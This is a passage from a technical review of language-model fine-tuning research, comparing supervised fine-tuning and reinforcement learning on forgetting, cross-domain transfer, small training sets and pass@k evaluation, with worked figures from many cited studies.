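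Copying a thinking style can't explain all of the damage. The model that learned from non-thinking solutions did almost as badly on IFEval and HaluEval, even though Qwen3-14B does well on both in non-thinking mode. Copying also can't explain the drop in programming, because thinking raises Qwen3-14B's score from 51.8% to 81.0%, but SFT on thinking solutions lowered the parent's score. SFT probably changed the style of the answers and also made some of the reasoning worse. These two problems would need different remedies, and tests after fine-tuning can help show whether an ability is gone or merely hidden.

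### Drift from the parent

Huan and colleagues also measured how far each model had moved from the parent. One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same possible tokens. For a derived model with probabilities P and a parent with probabilities Q, it is:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) × ln[P(token) / Q(token)]

The sum covers every possible next token, and the result is zero if the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose the parent gives two tokens a probability of 50% each. If the derived model changes this to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.02. It is 0.08 for 70% and 30%, and 0.37 for 90% and 10%.

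On MATH-500 mathematics problems, the divergence was 0.084 for the RL model and 0.372 for the model trained on non-thinking solutions. On IFEval, it was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for the other model. RL therefore changed the parent's predictions much less, and it changed them least on tasks unrelated to its training.

The two methods also changed different words. On one mathematics problem, the RL model's answer contained 15 tokens whose rank among the parent's predictions had shifted, such as "define" and "add". The SFT model's answer contained 390, including many uses of "wait" and "alternatively". The SFT answer was much longer, which exaggerates the difference in counts, but the average rank shift per token was also larger for the SFT model trained on non-thinking solutions (10.6 places, compared with 0.98 for RL).

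The evidence from inside the network is weaker. Each layer represents text as a long list of numbers. Huan and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce these lists to the two directions in which they vary most, then measured how far the average position moved during training. On mathematics, it moved 8.5 units with RL and about 20 with either kind of SFT. But on the non-reasoning tasks, it moved nearly the same distance with RL (36.9) as with SFT on thinking solutions (38.2), although one model improved on these tasks and the other lost more than half its average score.

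The general-purpose Qwen3-14B changed more internally than any of them in non-thinking mode, by 129.8 units, yet had the best scores on the non-reasoning tests. DAPO-Qwen-32B changed by only 1.1 units but lost 24 points on IFEval. The size of the internal change is therefore a poor guide to forgetting.

### Training on the model's own text

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to RL in the preprint. In the version for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, they more specifically identify the key as on-policy training, which uses text that the model wrote itself, whether the signal comes from RL or supervised learning. Such training should therefore preserve the model's other abilities even without RL. For example, a developer could sample several solutions from the parent, discard the wrong ones and use SFT on the rest.

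There is a mathematical reason why the source of the text may matter. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and let y* be the teacher's answer. SFT moves the weights in the direction that increases ln π(y*|x) fastest. RL moves them, on average, in the direction

Σ π(y|x) × R(y) × ∇ ln π(y|x)

where R(y) is the reward for answer y, the sum covers all possible answers, and ∇ denotes the direction of fastest increase. The two directions are identical if the reward is 1/π(y*|x) for the teacher's exact answer and zero for everything else. If the model would give that answer once in 1,000 attempts, SFT acts like RL with a reward of 1,000 for that answer and nothing for any other answer, even a correct one. The same holds for each token, so SFT pushes hardest on the words the model found least likely. Text that the model wrote itself contains fewer such words.

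*RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), offers a related explanation. Many different models can solve a new task equally well, and on-policy RL tends to find one close to the parent in KL divergence. For example, a parent model might answer A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, where B and C are both correct. Discarding the wrong attempts and training on the rest would produce a model that answers B 75% of the time and C 25%, a divergence of 0.92 from the parent. SFT on a teacher that always answers C would produce an equally accurate model with a divergence of 2.30.

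Shenfeld and colleagues found that how far a model diverged from its parent on the new task predicted how much it forgot, regardless of the training method. In a small artificial task, SFT on answers chosen to minimize this divergence caused even less forgetting than RL. This suggests that staying close to the parent is what limits forgetting, and that on-policy data is a convenient way to stay close. The results from DAPO-Qwen-32B show that RL doesn't guarantee that a model will stay close to its parent.

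Other evidence favours on-policy data. *One-Token Rollout* (2025) changes SFT so that the model samples candidates for each next token from its own predictions, and the token in the example answer determines the reward. This method did better than standard SFT on mathematics, programming and general reasoning. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a Qwen model that got worse after training on answers from a Llama model. Starting its answers with text from the original Qwen model improved its performance quickly, while the same text improved Llama models much more slowly. According to the post, this is evidence that SFT had pushed the model out of the style in which it reasoned best.

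Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested how models performed when the rules of their training tasks changed. In one task, a card game, the player must combine four numbers to make 24, and the new rules counted a king as 13 instead of 10. RL improved performance under the new rules, while SFT made it worse. Some SFT beforehand helped RL by teaching the model to answer in the right format. These results concern variations on the training task, so they don't show that RL preserves unrelated abilities, but they are consistent with the programming and healthcare scores in the mathematics experiment.

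### Learning rate and length of training

The mathematics experiment also used a learning rate 50 times higher for SFT (5 × 10⁻⁵) than for RL (1 × 10⁻⁶). With Adam, the usual optimiser, each update moves a weight by very roughly the learning rate. If both runs used Adam and kept these rates throughout, a weight could move by about 0.007 over SFT's 138 updates and about 0.0006 over RL's 560 (four per step). Part of RL's apparent advantage could therefore come from smaller weight changes.

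In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a smaller learning rate removes much of the harm from SFT while keeping comparable performance in the new domain. This is a serious objection to any claim that SFT is harmful in itself. The preprint by Huan and colleagues gives only one learning rate for each method, so its results can't separate the effect of the method from that of the rate.

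Even with a smaller learning rate, Lin and colleagues saw general abilities decline in some cases, so they compared several other remedies, including penalising large weights, averaging models and using LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the original weights. Their own method, Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting, reduces the influence of tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, because these otherwise cause the largest updates in SFT. It gave the best balance between performance in the new domain and general abilities, but no method removed the trade-off completely.

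*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* finds that when models are trained on long worked solutions, their performance in other domains first falls, then recovers and improves as training continues. Testing too early can therefore make a temporary dip look like lasting damage. SFT in the mathematics experiment made only one and a half passes over the data, so its models may have been in such a dip. The quality of the solutions and the ability of the parent model also affected the outcome.

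The advice to use a smaller learning rate and the advice to train longer may apply to different situations, though they seem contradictory because the first changes the model less and the second usually changes it more. A model learning facts or formats in a narrow domain may have little to gain elsewhere, so it makes sense to change it as little as possible. A model learning to reason may first copy surface features of the solutions, such as their length and stock phrases, and only later learn a method that works in other subjects. That would explain the recovery, but it wouldn't mean that a model recovers from every kind of SFT if training runs long enough.

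The case for on-policy data would be much stronger if it still performed better with the best learning rate for each method and after longer SFT runs. So far, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that SFT on another model's solutions can seriously damage other abilities under common settings, and that developers can avoid much of that damage without switching to RL.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

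LoRA restricts how the weights can change, which might protect the parent's other abilities. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared it with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. At the low ranks developers usually choose, LoRA learned substantially less of the new subject but preserved more of the parent's performance elsewhere. Some of this protection may come from learning less.

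More recent results suggest that LoRA need not learn less than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that it could match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind when the data exceeded the capacity of the add-on. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Using the same rate for both could therefore underestimate how much LoRA can learn, and might also overestimate how well it prevents forgetting. The comparison by Lin and colleagues suggests that LoRA isn't enough by itself, since it didn't eliminate the trade-off and their own method did better.

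Thinking Machines found that LoRA could match full fine-tuning in RL even at rank 1, the lowest possible. One reason is that RL provides little information per attempt. A reward that records only whether an answer is right carries at most one bit, so the rewards for the 1.15 million attempts in the mathematics experiment supplied less than 150 kilobytes. A rank-16 add-on to a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix takes up about 260 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. SFT provides information with every token of a solution, so it can fill a small add-on much sooner.

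## Cross-domain experiments: which subjects help or harm each other

Huan and colleagues trained on mathematics alone, so their experiment can't show whether another subject would have worked as well. In cross-domain experiments, researchers train copies of one parent model on different subjects and test every copy on all of them. Mathematics scores often rise whatever the training subject, while scores on logic and puzzles rise a lot only after training on those tasks. Training on one subject commonly lowers scores on others, but usually by a few points. Much of the apparent transfer to mathematics probably comes from drawing out ability that the parent already had, and some of it may depend on test questions that were in its pretraining data.

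### The transfer matrix

A transfer matrix is a table with a row for each training subject and a column for each test. The diagonal cells show how much training on a subject improves performance on that subject, and the other cells show transfer to other subjects.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, made one for Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained four copies with RL, each on 5,000 problems from one subject. The mathematics test was MATH-500 and the science test was GPQA. The logic problems were "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which every islander either always lies or always tells the truth and the solver must work out who does which. The puzzle set contained 36 other kinds of puzzle. The gains between the first and last training steps, in percentage points, were:

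| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on one of the other three subjects produced, on average, 82% of the gain on the mathematics test that training on mathematics did. The equivalent figure was 50% for science, but only 11% for logic and 12% for puzzles. The copy of the model trained on logic scored 97.7% on the logic test, while the others scored between 26% and 33%. On the puzzle test, no copy trained on another subject scored above 6.2%.

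If training on science, logic and puzzles each adds about 20 points in mathematics, the cause is probably something all three share, such as practice at finishing a solution and giving the answer in the required form. This problem is easier to see in the science column. GPQA questions have four options, so blind guessing would score 25%, but the model started at about 10% and reached only 19.6% after mathematics training. The nine-point gain is therefore weak evidence that mathematics taught it any science.

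### Mathematics, code and professional knowledge

Mathematics and programming both need exact, step-by-step reasoning, so training on one seems likely to help with the other. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, looked for this effect in released models and then in a controlled experiment. They first used 16 tests to compare 18 open RL models with the models these were trained from. The tests covered mathematics, coding and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medicine, law, finance and checking facts against tables. On average, the RL models gained 2.9 points on the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 points on the others.

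The average gain depends on two models, both from the Absolute Zero Reasoner family of coding models. They gained 30.1 and 25.0 points on coding, while the other 16 models lost an average of 0.2 points on their own training subjects. The parent of one of the two scored 0.5% on MBPP, a test of simple programming tasks, and the derived model scored 76.8%. The parent was built for coding and is unlikely to be that bad at simple tasks, so much of this gain is probably elicitation. Still, 13 of the 18 models did better relative to their parents on their own subjects than on others.

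Released models also differ in their data and training settings. In the controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues therefore trained three copies of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with the same RL settings and 40,000 problems each. Plain averages of the published scores give these changes, in percentage points:

| Trained on | Mathematics (4 tests) | Coding (7 tests) | Knowledge (5 tests) |
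|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +2.9 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Code | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Knowledge | +1.7 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

When Hu and colleagues weighted each test by its number of problems, the mathematics and code models both gained significantly on their own subjects, but no model gained significantly on the other two subjects combined. Hu and colleagues conclude that mathematics and code help each other but that neither helps with knowledge-intensive questions. In this experiment, though, mathematics helped with code but not the reverse.

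Mathematics training also seems to have harmed knowledge mainly in finance. The mathematics model's score on FinBench, a finance test, fell from 52.0% to 44.7%, but its average on the other four knowledge tests, which cover medicine, law and fact-checking, was unchanged.

The knowledge model's results are hard to interpret because it got worse at its own subject. Its rewards on the training problems rose by 71%, but what it learned didn't carry over even to other knowledge tests. Hu and colleagues suggest that knowledge questions have no common method. Legal and medical questions may have less in common than algebra and geometry do.

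The claim that training on mathematics helps code but not knowledge doesn't hold across model families. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics, its average score rose by ten points on the knowledge tests and fell by about two on coding. Most of the rise came from MedQA, a medical exam, where the score went from 20.1% to 53.5%. Most of the fall came from MBPP, where it went from 56.1% to 39.5%. Mathematics problems can't have taught the model that much medicine, so the MedQA gain also looks like elicitation.

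The starting model may also explain why RL on mathematics improved scores on all twelve tests for Huan and colleagues but not for Hu and colleagues. Huan and colleagues started with a larger model fresh from pretraining, while Hu and colleagues started with one that had already learned to reason by copying a stronger model's solutions, so RL had less hidden ability to bring out.

### The order of training

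Developers usually want a model that is good at several subjects, and the order in which it learns them can matter more than the choice of subjects. Yang, Wang and colleagues trained models on one subject and then another. The scores from these runs can be compared with one another but not with the matrix above, because training on logic alone scores 88.1% here and 97.7% there.

| Training | Mathematics (%) | Science (%) |
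|---|---|---|
| One subject only | 82.8 | 38.3 |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3 | 40.8 |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8 | 25.4 |

Training on science after mathematics left the model slightly better at both. Training on mathematics after science cut the science score by a third and also left the model worse at mathematics. Logic and science interfered in both orders, with the logic score falling by 5.1 points when science came second and 7.6 points when it came first.

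With three subjects, the differences were larger. Training on logic, then mathematics, then science gave an average of 70.0%. The reverse order gave 56.3%, and even logic, which was trained last, reached only 63.8%. The earlier training must have made logic harder to learn, because a model should forget its most recent subject least, so simple forgetting can't explain the low logic score.

Mixing the three subjects in one run avoided most of these problems. It gave the best average, 71.9%, and raised the logic score to 95.4%, higher than the score from training on logic alone. The mixed run used three times as many training problems as a single-subject run, so part of its lead over the single-subject models may come from extra training. But the sequential runs used the same three sets, and none matched the mixed run's average, although several beat it on mathematics.

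### Visual tasks and games

Harm should be most likely when two tasks look alike but reward different strategies. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested transfer with puzzles and games presented to a model as images. They trained a separate copy of the model on each of four games and tested each copy on all four.

In FrozenLake, the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles so that equal ones merge. Training a model on FrozenLake raised its score on that game from 0.3 to 97.7, but lowered its score on 2048 from 0.2 to −2.5 (scores are average rewards multiplied by 100). Meng and colleagues think the model learned cautious, local moves, which are wrong for a game that requires rearranging the whole board. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the model could hardly play 2048 even before this training.

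Transfer in the other direction was positive. Training on 2048 raised the FrozenLake score to 26.0, and training on Minesweeper raised it to 45.3. No game except 2048 itself raised the 2048 score by more than one point. So a task can benefit from training on other tasks while helping them little in return, which a symmetrical measure of task similarity can't capture.

Meng and colleagues trained on six categories of tasks that need only one answer and kept two tasks from each category for testing. Training on any of the categories improved the logic score, by 5.8 to 9.9 points, and training on puzzles improved it slightly more than training on logic did. The gains are again similar across categories, which suggests a shared cause.

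Geometry was the least useful category to train on. Training on it lowered the puzzle score from 7.5 to 4.1 and the score on algorithmic tasks, such as searching a grid, from 3.6 to 2.5. Many geometry tasks require only one number as the answer, such as an area, and Meng and colleagues suggest that the model learned to read the answer off the picture instead of working through the steps. Categories with more varied tasks, such as mental rotation and pattern completion, transferred better. This may be because variety forces a model to learn a method it can use elsewhere, or just because the more varied categories contain more tasks that resemble the tests.

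### Puzzles and games as training for mathematics

The most striking claims of far transfer are that models can get better at mathematics without training on it. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 5,000 knights-and-knaves problems, and the model's scores improved on the AIME and AMC mathematics competitions. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by having it play Kuhn poker, a three-card game, against itself. The model's results improved by more than 8% on both mathematics and general reasoning tests.

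Games and puzzles may teach habits that mathematics also needs, such as going through cases one by one or estimating the value of a choice. But a gain in mathematics isn't enough to show this, because some models improve even when the training contains no useful information.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems using RL with different rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards, 21.4 with random rewards, and 24.1 with rewards for wrong answers. Training on a single example also gave most of the full gain. The same methods often failed on Llama and OLMo models.

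RL with random rewards can amplify what a model already does most often, even though the rewards carry no information about which solutions are right. Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems by writing code without running it, and its answers tend to be better when it does. Shao and colleagues found that the share of such answers rose from 65% to more than 90% during training, even with spurious rewards. If random rewards can add 21 points, a similar gain after training on logic puzzles doesn't show that the model learned any mathematics from them.

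A second problem is contamination, which means that test questions appeared in a model's pretraining data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. It completed more than half of the questions word for word, but none from a test released after the model. They then generated arithmetic problems that the model couldn't have seen. On those, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

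This makes the mathematics column in the first matrix weaker evidence of transfer. The column shows MATH-500 scores for models trained from a Qwen parent, and every training subject produced a large gain. There was much less transfer to the logic and puzzle tests, where the parent's low scores suggest that it hadn't memorised the answers. However, the parent, Qwen3, is a later model than the one in *Spurious Rewards*, so random rewards may not affect it in the same way.

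The experiments on training order offer a better check. If logic taught the model something that mathematics training doesn't, a model trained on logic and then mathematics should beat one trained on mathematics alone. Yang, Wang and colleagues measured 82.9% with logic first and 82.8% with mathematics alone. Training on puzzles before mathematics was worse, at 79.7%. In that experiment, logic training seems to have brought out ability that mathematics training would have brought out anyway.

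There is good evidence that training on puzzles and games can raise the mathematics scores of Qwen models, which may be useful if puzzles are cheaper to produce than mathematics problems. It isn't established that this training teaches the models mathematics. A convincing test would be to train several model families on the same puzzles, once with correct rewards and once with random ones, and compare the results on new mathematics problems.

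Some positive results extend to other model families. Medical scores rose after mathematics training in a Llama model, although the size of the rise suggests that the training elicited ability the model already had. Training on a well-chosen mixture of subjects helped both a Qwen and a Llama model, as described below. The weakest result is the transfer from mathematics to code, which appeared in the controlled experiment with a Qwen-based parent model but not with a Llama one.

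### From sports to health and from poetry to idioms

Far transfer can occur without RL or mathematics. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to draw uncertain conclusions from little evidence. For example, a model might read about a few matches between players and estimate how strong one of them is. A language model wrote these scenarios and turned each one into a probabilistic program, which calculates how likely each possible answer is given the evidence. The researchers then used SFT to train other models to reproduce these probabilities on a scale from 0 to 100.

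A version of Llama-3-8B trained only on sports scenarios also made smaller errors on health scenarios, which asked about patients or treatments. Since the facts are so different, this suggests that the model learned something about weighing evidence. But this is a weak test of far transfer, because the same process produced both sets of scenarios, and they share a layout and kinds of question. The untrained model tended to put too much probability on multiples of ten, so part of the gain could come from learning to use the answer scale. Oddly, Gemini-3.1-Pro, a much stronger model, did worse than the untrained Llama model. Success on these questions may depend partly on matching the assumptions of the programs behind them.

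Better evidence comes from tests that other researchers wrote. After training with this method, the Llama model's average error on OpenEstimate, a test of estimating real-world quantities, fell from 29.0 to 23.3. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose only from 60.0% to 61.2%, but its confidence matched its accuracy much more closely than before. This match also improved in a Qwen model. The method therefore seems to make models less overconfident in general, while adding much less to their knowledge.

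In *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026) used SFT to train four models on up to 1,000 Arabic examples about culture, proverbs or poetry. Training on culture didn't reliably help with proverbs or idioms, even though these often depend on shared customs, and training on proverbs or poetry didn't help with culture. Training on one cultural dataset lowered the proverb scores of the two models built for Arabic by 3.0 and 3.7 points.

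Only poetry reliably helped, raising idiom scores by an average of 2.3 points. A control dataset of Arabic grammar and general language questions lowered them by 2.4 points, so extra Arabic alone doesn't explain the gain. However, Attia and colleagues made about 15 such comparisons, and luck alone would make at least one look this strong about a quarter of the time. The idiom test also had only 150 items.

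More surprisingly, the control dataset improved all four models on the test of cultural knowledge, by an average of 2.4 points, while neither cultural dataset did. Attia and colleagues suspect that weak Arabic was limiting the models more than a lack of cultural knowledge. A training dataset can seem related to a test without addressing the model's main difficulty.

### What predicts transfer

Shared structure is the most obvious candidate. To measure it, Hu and colleagues had one model solve 1,470 test problems and another label every step of the solutions, for example as planning, calculating or checking. They then compared how often each kind of step occurred in each subject, using the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the KL divergences in the two directions:

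J(P, Q) = D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P)

Mathematics and code were the most alike, at 0.18, compared with 0.29 for mathematics and knowledge and 0.69 for code and knowledge. This fits the transfer from mathematics to code. But the measure gives the same value in both directions, so it can't explain why code didn't help mathematics.

A more direct approach is to look at how each subject changes the weights. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, did this during RL on six subjects. For each subject, training calculates a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights increases the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. If gᵢ is the gradient for subject i, θ stands for the weights and η is the size of the step, the effect of training on subject i on the loss for subject j is approximately:

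Lⱼ(θ − ηgᵢ) ≈ Lⱼ(θ) − η(gᵢ · gⱼ)

A step on one subject also helps the other if the dot product gᵢ · gⱼ is positive, meaning the two gradients point in similar directions, and harms it if the dot product is negative. The approximation holds only for small steps, so the comparison has to be repeated as training continues.

Yang, Liu and colleagues used these comparisons to decide which subject to train on next. Their curriculum favours subjects whose gradients agree with those of the other subjects. To a lesser extent, it also favours subjects on which the model gets some answers right and some wrong, because a model learns little through RL from problems it always solves or always fails.

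On Qwen3-1.7B, the curriculum averaged 33.9% across 14 tests, compared with 31.8% for choosing subjects at random. On Llama3.2-3B, it averaged 31.3%, compared with 29.2%. The gain of 2.1 points is modest, but it appeared in both model families, and the extra calculations added less than 1% to training time. A version that used only an estimate of how much the model could currently learn from each subject was barely better than random on Qwen and worse on Llama, so the information about transfer seems to matter.

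Training on questions about tables helped other subjects most. It raised scores on simulation (predicting what a program does) by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 for the same amount of mathematics. Mathematics and code helped other subjects least, and their gradients agreed least with each other, even though their solution steps are similar. Two subjects can use the same kinds of step while training changes different weights.

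Exposure in pretraining may explain much of this pattern. Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen improves so easily at mathematics because it has already seen a great deal of it. Yang, Liu and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics helps other subjects so little because it only refines a skill that is already strong. The two explanations are compatible, since a subject the model knows well would be easy to improve by training on other subjects, but training on it would add little that is new. Logic and puzzles, which are probably rarer in pretraining data, would need direct training.

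The Arabic results partly fit this explanation, because the cultural dataset that harmed the two Arabic models tended to help the two multilingual ones, which had more left to learn. But none of these experiments varied the pretraining data, so the exposure explanation remains a hypothesis. Testing it would require a transfer matrix for each of several otherwise identical models pretrained on different amounts of mathematics.

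## Small-data experiments: how few examples are enough, and for what

To test how little training is needed to draw out abilities a model already has, researchers have cut the training set to a thousand examples, and then to one. These tiny sets can produce large gains in mathematics, but the models that gain most had already been trained on a great deal of it. Teaching a model facts or a language that it lacks takes far more text, often billions of tokens.

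### A thousand examples of style

The idea that fine-tuning mostly sets a model's style became popular in 2023. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a Meta model that had only been pretrained, on 1,000 prompts with good responses. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The set totaled about 750,000 tokens, and the final model was trained on it for between five and ten passes, or roughly 160 to 310 steps.

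Human raters compared responses to 300 new prompts from LIMA, a LLaMA 65B model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, with those of other models. They judged LIMA's responses at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and usually preferred them to those of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with people.

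The test tends to favor the hypothesis because many of the prompts asked for things like advice or a travel plan, and a rater's preference between two such answers depends a lot on tone and layout. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) used harder questions to compare a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either school mathematics or multi-step reasoning. The task-specific examples worked far better. So a small dataset can change more than style, though a thousand school problems are probably too few to teach arithmetic to a model that knows none.

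### A thousand worked solutions

In early 2025, two groups applied the same idea to competition mathematics. Both used SFT on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model that already followed instructions. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained it on 1,000 questions with long reasoning written by a Gemini model, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used 817 mathematics problems, with solutions from people and from several models. The scores, in per cent, were:

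| Test | Parent, as tested for s1 | s1 | Parent, as tested for LIMO | LIMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 16.5 | 57.1 |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 92.6 | 79.4 | 94.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 49.0 | 56.6 | 48.0 | 66.7 |

The parent model is the same in both columns, but its AIME scores differ by ten points. Muennighoff and colleagues took one answer per problem, always choosing the most probable token, while Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts sampled more randomly. With only 30 problems in the test, this difference in method matters, so the two gains can't be compared directly.

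Adding the word "Wait" whenever s1 tried to stop reasoning made it continue, which raised its test scores further, to 56.7% on AIME and 59.6% on GPQA. This adds no knowledge, and much of the training data apparently added none either, since a grading model judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 set to be correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones on purpose to show the model a process of reasoning. Training on their full pool of 59,000 examples gave no substantial improvement over the best thousand.

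LIMO improved outside its training subject, with its science score rising by almost 19 points. Its score on a Chinese mathematics competition also rose, from 27.3% to 75.4%, although its training set contained no problems in Chinese. s1 is weaker evidence of transfer to science, because its thousand training questions included some from physics and biology. However, Huan and colleagues found that LIMO's instruction-following score fell by about three points.

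In the most informative experiment in *LIMO*, Ye and colleagues trained an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 solutions. It reached only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500. The newer parent had seen better pretraining data, particularly in mathematics and code. Ye and colleagues conclude that the number of examples needed depends less on the difficulty of the task than on how complete the parent's knowledge is and how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge. They didn't report the older model's scores before training, so we can compare the two models' final scores but not how much each improved.

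The figure of 817 examples also leaves out the work of selecting them. Ye and colleagues started from tens of millions of problems and used strong reasoning models to discard the easy ones. Carelessly selected data can make a model worse, even when there is much more of it. When Ye and colleagues trained the same starting model on 100,000 solutions from a public collection, its average score over ten tests dropped from 49.9% to 32.3%, while LIMO, trained on the 817 examples, averaged 72.8%.

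### One training problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already specialised in mathematics, on a single problem. With the best single problem, its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average on six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave 73.6% and 35.9%.

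Another problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail, worked almost as well. Its last step is to find the cube root of 2,048, and the untrained model usually reached that step. The answer key gave 12.8, but in 128 attempts, 58% of the model's answers were 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place. The problem therefore taught the model almost no mathematics.

What did the training change, then? Further experiments by Wang and colleagues on the same model and the sail problem give a fairly clear answer:

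| Treatment | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0 |
| No training, solved problem shown in the prompt | 59.0 |
| RL with 4 as the "correct" answer | 57.0 |
| RL with 929,725 as the "correct" answer | 64.4 |
| RL with a reward for any readable final answer | 65.4 |
| RL with 12.8 as the correct answer | 72.8 |

Some of these scores are the best from any point in a run, so differences of a point or two mean little. Rewarding the model for any answer the marking program could read, right or wrong, produced about 29 of the 37 points. The untrained model had put its answer in the required box in only 60% of its responses. Rewarding the right answer added about seven points, which may be a real improvement in reasoning. For the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, putting the solved problem in the prompt raised the score from 51.0% to 75.4% without training, and RL on that problem gave a score of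 79.2%.

The gains outside mathematics were small. Training on the best single problem raised the score on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, from 48.0% to 55.8%, and on the harder ARC-Challenge from 30.2% to 33.4%. Training on all 1,209 problems lowered the ARC-Easy score to 42.2%.

Other parent models gained less. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 40.8% to 45.8% on MATH-500 after training on the sail problem alone, and training on 1,209 problems did no better. This fits the finding in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen's mathematics models improve under almost any reward.

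A run on one problem can still involve a lot of training. The program made 1,024 attempts at the problem in every step, and the best run lasted 2,000 steps, for a total of about two million attempts. That is more than in the whole RL run by Huan and colleagues on 47,000 problems. The model reached nearly perfect accuracy on its one problem within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising slowly long afterwards. Near the end of the run with the sail problem, its reasoning on that problem turned into multilingual gibberish around a correct calculation, while its answers to the test questions stayed normal.

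### The pass@k test

These results suggest that RL brings out abilities and adds few. The standard way to check is to give the parent more attempts. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its expected score on it is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a parent model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. RL raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the parent almost always solves both, while the RL model still solves only A, so the parent scores nearly 100% and the RL model 50%.

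*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RL models with their Qwen and Llama parents on mathematics, programming and problems with images. In almost every comparison, the RL models were better on one attempt, but the parents overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a parent with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version at 128 attempts. The parents solved nearly all the problems that the RL models solved, and they also gave high probability to the RL models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes existing solutions more likely and adds no fundamentally new ones.

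With a large *k*, a model can get a problem right by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. In a set of school problems that the parent solved less than 5% of the time, 24 of the 25 it got right had at least one solution with valid reasoning, as did five of the six AIME problems they could judge. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass all the tests. Luck probably explains some of the parents' lead on AIME, but it can't explain the pattern as a whole.

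By contrast, a Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored well above its parent model at every *k* that Yue and colleagues tried. On this test, SFT on a stronger model's solutions can add abilities that RL alone does not, as Li and Liu also argue.

### Whether RL can add abilities

RL can't do much with a problem that the model always fails. The usual algorithm scores each attempt against the others in its group:

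advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation

If a model fails every attempt at a problem during RL, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems most useful for extending a model's abilities therefore give the weakest training signal. It proposes finding the limit of what the model can solve, adding a few worked solutions from a teacher there, and then continuing with RL. This may well work, but any new ability could come from the teacher rather than from RL.

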